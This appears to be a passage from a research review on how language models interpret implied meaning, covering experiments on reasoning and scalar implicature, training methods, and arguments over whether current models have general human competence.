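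| | "Some" | "Or" | Graded words | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +5.5 | +6.5* |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +4.0 | +2.5* |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −30.8 | −24.7 | −0.3* | +3.2* |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −57.6 | −32.9 | +26.0 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +7.5 | +6.2* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +8.9 | +1.9* | +41.7 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6* | +20.8 | +2.5* |

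Thinking reduced the pragmatic reading of "some", of "or", or of both in 30 of 40 open models. The first test used only 26 to 33 questions per word, but the pattern held when many of the models answered 300 per word.

Inferences that depend on a particular situation tended to improve with thinking on. Qwen3-8B gained 17.5 points on a second set of indirect answers, 10.7 on figurative language and 9.9 on presuppositions in natural text. None of the 14 models tested on both the second set of indirect answers and the presuppositions did clearly worse on either. This may be because getting from gloves to fingerprints takes several steps, and a model that writes them out is less likely to miss one. Interpreting "some" requires only a comparison with "all", so further reasoning may instead lead the model to the strict meaning of "some", which doesn't rule out "all".

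### Answers at successive points in the reasoning

Kou and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning after a set number of tokens and made it answer, to find out when its reading of "some" changed. With no reasoning, Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic reading 36% of the time. This rose to 52% after 128 tokens and fell to 1% by the end of the reasoning. Some other models, including Qwen3-32B, showed the fall without the rise.

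The title of the study describes this sequence as entertaining the pragmatic reading and then cancelling it. In 67% of Qwen3-8B's attempts at "some" questions, at least one early answer was pragmatic and the final one literal. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers checked up to eight points in each attempt. A model that gave the pragmatic answer at random 13% of the time would do so at least once in eight tries with probability

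1 − 0.87⁸ ≈ 0.67

The average curve is better evidence, since random answers would not produce a steady decline.

Neither the default account of scalar implicature nor the effort account fits the whole curve. The fall fits the default account better, but without thinking, Qwen3-8B chose the pragmatic reading only about a third of the time, too rarely to call it a default. A little thinking made that reading more common, as the effort account predicts.

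### Exceptions and answer formats

Four of the 40 open models moved towards the pragmatic reading, as did DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In most of the questions, however, the pragmatic answer was "yes", so a model that simply said "yes" more often would have looked more pragmatic. Kou and colleagues checked for this in three ways:

1. They removed the speaker's sentence and counted how often the model still said "yes".
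2. They reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer.
3. They replaced "yes" and "no" with three options: the second sentence must be true, may be true or must be false.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed all three checks. With thinking on, it said "yes" more often even when it wasn't shown the speaker's sentence, and it became more literal in both of the other formats. Claude Opus 4.8 shifted slightly towards the pragmatic reading with either wording of the question, but showed no clear change when given three answer options. DeepSeek V4 was tested only on the original version, so its apparent exception may also reflect a greater tendency to say "yes".

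The format also matters for models that became more literal. With the reworded question, thinking made Qwen3-8B more pragmatic, by 23 points from nearly zero, so its fall in the original format was partly a shift towards answering "no". It also became more literal with three options, but the question in that format is whether the second sentence follows if the first is true, which sounds like a logic exercise. Qwen3.5-9B more clearly became more literal, since it did so in all three formats. GPT-5 became more literal in the original and three-option formats, but its change on the reworded question was too small to be clear.

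### When a literal reading is not an error

Whether "some" implies "not all" depends partly on what the speaker knows. If an engineer who has seen only half of the test results says "Some of the tests failed", a colleague has no reason to conclude that the rest passed. The inference is safer if the engineer has seen every result.

Kou and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios that varied what the speaker knew. A panel of annotators judged 24 of them and agreed in every case that "some" was misleading only if the speaker had checked everything. Most models' answers depended little on what the speaker knew. GPT-OSS-120B did distinguish informed from uninformed speakers, but the gap between its answers for the two fell from 84 points at low reasoning effort to 62.5 at high effort. This is better evidence that longer reasoning does harm than a general drop in pragmatic readings would be, because here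 the context makes one reading more suitable, but it comes from a single model.

The main questions have no human baseline, so their results can't show whether thinking made models answer less like people. In one question, the speaker says that all teenagers criticize Guy, and the model has to decide whether the speaker believes that "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. The test treats "yes" as the pragmatic answer because "some" suggests "not all". After some thinking, a model answered "no" because if all teenagers criticize Guy, some do. The test counts this as a literal reading, though many people would probably agree with it. The effect of thinking also depends on how the two sentences relate. For "some", Qwen3.8-27B's pragmatic readings fell by 60 points when both sentences were negative but rose by 56 when only the first was.

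People disagree even on simpler sentences. Kou and colleagues cite experiments in which between 54% and 100% of adults, depending on the task, rejected "Some elephants are mammals". A model that gave the literal reading half the time might resemble people on one task but not on another. Qwen3-8B gave it 99% of the time after thinking, which is harder to reconcile with any of these experiments.

### Where the literal habit comes from

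Kou and colleagues compared versions of the same models from different stages of training, all answering without thinking, and the results don't support a single cause. They had expected the cause to be reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because it may reward strict logic. In OLMo-3, the base model chose the pragmatic reading of "some" 76% of the time. The rate fell to 40% after the developers fine-tuned that model on worked reasoning, but was 78% after they instead applied reinforcement learning on mathematics directly to it. In another model, DeepSeek's fine-tuning on worked reasoning raised the rate from 41% to 86%.

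After preference training, Tülu 3 8B took "some" to mean "not all" 14% of the time, down from 46%. On AltPrag, the same stage improved the model's explanations of speakers' intentions. A general score for pragmatic ability would hide the fact that one stage of training can make a model better at explaining indirect remarks but less likely to take "some" as "not all".

How the reasoning starts also affects the interpretation. In one experiment, researchers supplied the first sentence of Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning. A sentence about what the speaker intended to convey raised the pragmatic reading of "some" from 1% to 45%, slightly above the 40% the model gave without thinking. Sentences of the same length that called for careful reasoning or strict logic raised it to only 12% and 5%, respectively. The model could therefore still draw the inference, but had been reasoning about what the words strictly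 entail. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3-8B, which reached only 13% with the sentence about intention and 9% with the one about logic.

### Teaching a model to compare alternatives

If a model can draw an inference but often doesn't, training might help even without new information about people. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, had models generate their own training material, using no human labels and no stronger model. For Qwen3-14B, the procedure was as follows:

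1. The model wrote about 6,000 questions on short situations, each with an answer. It then rated their quality, and the researchers kept the better half.
2. It answered these questions with instructions to compare what the speaker said with what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else.
3. The model checked its answers, and 2,816 passed. The researchers fine-tuned it on nearly all of these without the instructions, so that it would learn to make the comparison unprompted.
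4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded answers that the judge accepted as correct.

The second step resembles Grice's reasoning about what a speaker could have said instead. To test whether this comparison with alternatives mattered, Park and colleagues trained another version the same way but asked it to reason only about the meaning in context.

| | Before training | Trained without the comparison | Trained with the comparison | People |
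|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pragmatic phenomena | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Yes-or-no implicatures | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| Metonymy, as in "the White House announced" | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The full method raised accuracy by 5.5 points on average and the version without the comparison raised it by 3.0, so more than half of the gain came from self-training in general. The full method did better on all three tests, but with standard errors between 1.4 and 2.8 points, the benefit of the comparison is uncertain on any one of them.

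The final scores match the human averages, although the model may get different items wrong. On the mixed test, the training roughly halved the errors that Park and colleagues attributed to literal reading or to missing the speaker's intention, but it didn't reduce unsupported inferences. A model trained this way may therefore still read too much into a scene, as newer models did with the sheepish parent in DRInQ.

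The method did not fully prevent the shift toward literal readings either. When Kou and colleagues tested the 8B version with thinking on, it gave the pragmatic reading of "some" 19% of the time. The original model gave that reading 0% of the time with thinking on and 30% with it off.

The gains are still informative because the model supplied both the questions and the answers, so it is unlikely to have learned social facts that were absent from its parameters. More outside data doesn't always help. An earlier method that trains on human-labelled questions about social situations lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the mixed test from 73% to 67%.

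### Rewarding descriptions that are short and work

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models the shorthand that people develop in reference games. They note that training on human preferences tends to make replies longer. They instead trained a speaker model on simulated games with a listener model. The speaker produced four descriptions of each picture, and the listener tried to identify the picture from each one. The training favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess.

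Suppose the four descriptions have 12, 8, 5 and 3 words, and the listener understands all but the shortest. The training favours the five-word description over the other three. It would not favour five words over 12 if only success counted, and it would favour the three-word description, which the listener did not understand, if only brevity counted.

The training never compared a description with an earlier one for the same picture, so it did not directly teach the model to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. But a listener who has already seen how the speaker describes a picture can identify it from fewer words, so shorter descriptions succeed more often in later rounds.

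The model then described new pictures to people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and its success rate rose by about 15%. With tangrams, they became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. A model trained only for success was more accurate with both kinds of picture, but its messages were much longer. Training only for brevity made messages shorter but harder to understand.

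People also responded faster to the model with both rewards than to the one trained only for success, probably in part because they had less to read. Because people could only click on a picture, the experiment doesn't show whether the model would adopt a partner's label or handle a question, both of which were problems in the games with GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained models on examples of human dialogue instead of using a reward for success. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mention more than once, and trained the models to keep the first mention full and to prefer the shorter later mention to a repeat of the first. A special marker before each repeated mention helped the models tell first mentions from later ones.

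Hua and colleagues tested the models on a word game in which the speaker has to describe an object, such as a dustpan, without using its name. The models had never trained on this game, but their messages became up to 26% shorter over its six rounds, and the listener's accuracy rose. The listener was GPT-4o mini, so the result doesn't show how well people would understand the descriptions. Human speakers' messages also became shorter, but this appeared in the data only after the researchers excluded 35.5% of the speakers for constantly changing their wording, which some thought the instructions required.

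### Data, incentives and questions

The strongest evidence for a missing incentive comes from shared labels. Models began to use them once training rewarded success and brevity together, without any new data from people playing the game. Pairs of GPT-5.5 copies did much the same when told to be brief, so they could already shorten their descriptions but lacked a reason to. The television scripts are harder to classify. They gave the models examples, but pretraining text probably contains plenty of dialogue in which people shorten a name, so the preference for the shorter name may have mattered more than the examples.

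Missing training data explains less of the shortfall in pragmatics. Larger amounts of pretraining text seem to help base models, but PragReST improved interpretation using only what a model had already learned. None of these experiments tested tone of voice, glances or private history, so models may still lack evidence about those cues.

Some of a model's literal answers are due to how researchers question it. Thinking made Claude Sonnet 4.6 look more pragmatic in one format and more literal in two others, although its parameters never changed. But the way a model is questioned can't be the whole cause, because OLMo-3 became more literal between two stages of training while the questions and the prompt stayed the same.

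## What the failures imply about general human competence

Changing the prompt, adding a stage of training or allowing more time to reason can change whether a model draws an inference, so a single failure doesn't directly show what the model lacks. Critics nevertheless cite such failures as evidence that language models are far from general human competence, meaning an ordinary adult's ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. They argue that we credit other people with general intelligence because of what they do, without looking inside their heads, and that current models qualify by the same standard.

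### Failures on easy tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has often argued from mistakes that look absurd to people. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* reconstructs his reasoning about early GPT models: they make mistakes that no person would make, so they must lack the ability to model the world. Applied to general competence, the argument is:

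1. A system with general competence reliably does what any adult finds easy.
2. Language models fail at some of these tasks, such as the car wash question.
3. Therefore, language models lack general competence.

Turing Award winner Yann LeCun makes a similar argument about physical tasks. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that, in an April 2026 lecture, he called current systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" because they can't predict the results of their actions. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative. He wasn't talking about pragmatics, but a model that recommends walking to a car wash has also failed to predict a result, which is that the user will arrive without the car.

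If "reliably" means never failing, people don't qualify either. In Rapidata's survey, 28.5% of people chose to walk to the car wash. People also miss false assumptions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson described this effect, called the Moses illusion, in 1981. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. The risk of doing this is greatest when nobody has given the test to people, as with the sentences about Larry's car.

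However, human error doesn't excuse every error by a model. People tend to fall for the Moses question because Moses resembles Noah, and they notice the mistake if the question names Nixon instead. The relevant comparison is how often people and models fail on the same items. Six of the ten models in CORE-100 were clearly worse than people at telling when a condition applied. This suggests that those six models handle unstated conditions worse than people do, which is a much narrower claim than that language models lack general competence.

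The argument also doesn't show how far a system falls short of general human competence. It leads to the same conclusion whether the system fails one easy task or a thousand.

### Performance and competence

A system may fail a test of an ability it has. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, babies look longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they expect things to fall. They still drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know this, perhaps only because they can't yet control their hands well.

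A fair test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language to test whether only his vocal tract prevented him from speaking. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the ability itself.

Firestone draws three rules for fair comparisons from research on programs that classify images:

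1. Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to an image can make a program mistake a cat for a dog, although people see no difference. When researchers put a simulated retina in front of several programs, the changes needed to fool them made the cat look like a dog to people too.
2. Give people the machine's limits. One program labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.
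3. Fit the task to each of them. As researchers cropped images more tightly, people's accuracy dropped suddenly at a certain size, while the programs' accuracy declined gradually. The programs showed the same sudden drop when researchers used crops chosen for them.

One difference persisted under all three rules. Nine networks did no better than chance, or barely better, at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Neither limited eyesight nor the list of labels could explain this, so Firestone considers it a deep difference.

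By these rules, GPT-5.2's falling accuracy in the basket games is weak evidence of a missing ability, because the model no longer had the pictures from earlier rounds. CORE-100 is a fairer test, since people and models read the same text and chose between the same two actions. But the models had to state their choice before any reasoning in their reply, whereas people could think first.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that failure always shows a lack of ability, and describe three other possible causes:

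1. The test may make extra demands. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.
2. The model may have too little computation. In one test sentence, someone putting glow sticks into jars needs larger jars, and an experimental model had to fill in what was too big. It first preferred "jars", then switched to "glow sticks" when it could run more internal steps.
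3. Another process in the network may interfere. A network that has learned a general method of addition can still give wrong answers because of sums it memorized earlier.

A defender could explain away any failure this way, so Millière and Rathkopf treat each explanation as a claim to test by removing the suspected obstacle or examining the network.

In pragmatics, it is harder to say what counts as an obstacle. If a hint about the car makes a model answer "drive", the hint may have removed an obstacle, or it may have done the work the question was meant to test. Someone who asks for advice expects the listener to notice unprompted that the car has to come along. More thinking time or a clearer answer format would still leave the model to notice this itself, but a list of things to notice would not.

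### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Critics also use failures to cast doubt on successes:

1. On some tasks, models get right answers by relying on a cue that happens to accompany them.
2. A right answer doesn't reveal whether it came from such a cue.
3. Therefore, success on other tasks is weak evidence of ability until someone has ruled out such cues there.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that classified skin lesions very accurately but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the image contained a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue more generally that similar behaviour can come from different processes. They describe a study in which models often agreed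 with people about which news sources were reliable but used different criteria. When there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment, while models gave confident verdicts.

A process that differs from the human one can still be good. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that only the human method can be general. For example, a program with a general addition algorithm can add new numbers even if people use a different algorithm, whereas a program that only looks up memorized sums can't.

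The philosopher Tim Maudlin defends considering how answers are produced in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A shopper can normally recognize fruit at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if the shopper knew that many people had been making imitation fruit. Similarly, Maudlin argues, good answers are better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine, because we know that other people produce answers in roughly the way we do.

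Maudlin agrees with Millière and Rathkopf that a lookup table isn't intelligent. But he wants to know whether a system works similarly to us, while they want to know whether its method still works on new cases. Researchers can test the latter directly by reversing a cue, as in HANS, or changing one relevant fact, as in CORE-100.

When a model succeeds at one task by relying on a cue, its other successes are doubtful to the extent that a similar cue could have produced them. The word "work" may be enough to sort replies to invitations, but it is hard to imagine a word that would reveal the answer to a research problem in mathematics.

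Even a clear failure can be ambiguous. Mitchell describes an Apple study that added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, which made models' accuracy drop substantially. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are "a bit smaller than average". The answer is

44 + 58 + 88 = 190

Someone who subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185, which is wrong. The mistake could come from following Grice's maxim of Relation, since there is no reason to mention the small kiwis unless they matter.

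### Fluency and the observer

A further argument is about the people who judge the models:

1. Among people, fluent language usually goes with understanding, so observers treat it as a sign of understanding.
2. Language models produce fluent language whether or not they understand.
3. Therefore, observers tend to overrate how much language models understand.

LeCun said in the Brown lecture that current systems "fool us into thinking they are smart because they manipulate language". At a summit in India earlier that year, he blamed a tendency to anthropomorphize systems that reproduce some human functions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, think that even experts do this automatically. They analysed hundreds of thousands of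 research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms were common and becoming more so.

The tangram games support this argument. With the right instructions, GPT-5 convinced most of its partners that it was a person, although these pairs played much worse than human pairs. But the argument is only a reason to distrust impressions. Style can influence a person or a model that grades explanations, but it doesn't affect whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches an answer key. Observers could also overrate a system that is very capable.

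### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a test can measure understanding in people but not in models. The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels each possible example as valid or invalid, and a misunderstanding as an interpretation that gets some of those labels wrong. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. For instance, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong.

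A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

A model has potemkin understanding if it answers everything in S correctly but its interpretation still differs from f*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades built to look like real settlements. This possibility directly challenges Chen and colleagues, because behaviour that is good evidence of understanding in a person may not be good evidence of it in a model.

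Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had the models use the concepts they had defined correctly. In a separate test, each model produced examples and later judged whether they fitted the concept. The table gives error rates for four models, with the last column showing how often a model disagreed with itself:

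| | Classifying examples | Producing an example | Editing an example | Judging its own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |

In the paper, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the figures for classifying and self-judging so that random guessing would score 1. Their overall classification score of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong.

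"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that the models' concepts are incoherent. This fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which often rejected their own examples of a concept. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely did, yet made about as many classification errors. These two look more like a student who consistently misunderstands a concept, although they may also have rejected fewer examples because theirs were easier to judge.

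The main weakness is the lack of a measured human baseline. Students often memorize definitions they can't apply. If people who define a concept correctly also misclassify a quarter of the examples, the definition isn't a keystone for people either, and the models' errors aren't peculiar to machines. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they don't report how often people err on the whole test. They also tried a stricter keystone, which added several correct classifications to the requirement, but the models' later answers were only modestly better.

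Firestone's distinction suggests another objection. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, then fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. Language models process tokens and don't hear the words, so rhyme may be hard for them even if they understand the scheme. Difficulty with sound would not explain errors in game theory.

### Mathematics and puzzles

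Mitchell notes that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in current AI systems. If so, a model's failure at one task doesn't predict failure at another either. We would doubt an adult's other advice if they seriously recommended walking to a car wash to get a car washed, but the same mistake is much weaker evidence about a model's other abilities.

Recent results in mathematics show how large the differences can be. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, the best model scored about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the test saturated. It had corrected the problem set in the meantime, so the two scores aren't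 strictly comparable, but the corrections can account for only part of the rise.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, is closer to what critics have in mind, because people can solve every puzzle in it. The foundation reported these scores during 2026 in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best model at the March release | 0.50% |
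| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September, standard software | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September, with OpenAI's features for managing context | 99.9% |

Astra's two scores date from the same day and differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms. The other score is relevant to competence in Firestone's sense because it shows what the model can do with more suitable support. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

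In March, a critic could have used ARC-AGI-3 to make a straightforward argument from easy tasks. Models did fail the test, but no one could tell from that failure how quickly they would improve. Critics can reply that the improvement was only on a benchmark. New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) quotes Capraro's objection that benchmark performance is different from the ability to handle novelty. This reply is weaker because the puzzles were meant to be unfamiliar, although developers can train on similar ones once they know the format. The scores also don't refute LeCun's claim about the physical world, which neither test measures.

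Models don't always do better at technical tasks than at everyday ones. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the human raters on CORE-100 but solved almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra seems to have no published results on CORE-100 or DRInQ, so we can't yet compare its 97.6% in mathematics with its score on either test.

With such an uneven profile, there is no single distance to human level. Suppose that a model is 60 points ahead of people in mathematics and 20 points behind them in understanding indirect requests. If mathematics has weight w and indirect requests have weight 1 − w, the model's average distance behind people is

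D = 20(1 − w) − 60w = 20 − 80w

The model is 12 points behind if mathematics has a weight of 0.1, level at 0.25, and 20 points ahead at 0.5. The right weight depends on what someone wants the model to do, so the scores can't determine it. An average may also be the wrong measure, because some skills can't make up for the lack of others. For example, being able to prove theorems doesn't help a secretary who misunderstands requests.

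Chen and colleagues use levels of evidence rather than a single number. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they think current models have reached both the level of ordinary conversation and an expert level. Besides olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving, the expert level includes competent practical reasoning. The failures on unstated conditions are evidence against competent practical reasoning, however well a model does in mathematics.

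### When a pragmatic failure is informative

A failure is stronger evidence of a model's limits if it persists across generations. On DRInQ's hard items, GPT-5 did no better than the older GPT-4o, even though the selection of items put GPT-4o at a disadvantage. Newer models also still lose accuracy when an instruction arrives in fragments, though less than older ones did. Neither result covers the models of September 2026.

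The failure should also persist when the prompt is reworded. Gemini Flash-Lite's failure on the Larry sentences disappeared once the prompt stated the rule, so it was weak evidence about what the model could do. The difficulty with objects that have to be at the destination is better established, because it appears in questions about tyres as well as car washes and across several phrasings.

Most importantly, the failure should predict mistakes in practical work. Mitchell writes that benchmark performance rarely predicts what a system can do in the real world, but she doesn't cite a study that measured this. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point to economic evidence, including a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But slow adoption could keep productivity growth low even if the systems were fully competent.

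Research on social bias gives some reason for caution about predicting a model's behavior in use from its test scores. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) contrasts "trick tests" with evaluation in realistic use, and cites earlier work reporting that measures of bias inside a model don't correlate with bias in its applications. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of pragmatics that checks whether models with low scores on a test like CORE-100 make more mistakes in practical use.

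A simple correlation between the two would not be enough, because more capable models may do better at everything. Researchers would have to control for general ability. If x is the pragmatic score, y is success at work and z is a general score, the correlation that remains after removing the influence of z is

r = (rₓᵧ − rₓ_z · rᵧ_z) / √((1 − rₓ_z²)(1 − rᵧ_z²))

Suppose that pragmatic scores correlate with success at work at 0.70, which looks impressive, but that both correlate with general ability at 0.80. The remaining correlation is

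(0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36 ≈ 0.17

In that case, the pragmatic test would add little to what the general score already predicts.

A better study would also give agents real tasks in two versions, one that states every condition and one that leaves a condition for the agent to infer. If low scores on CORE-100 predicted failure mainly when a condition was unstated, the test would be measuring a specific weakness that matters in practice. If they predicted failure equally in both versions, the test would mostly be measuring general ability.
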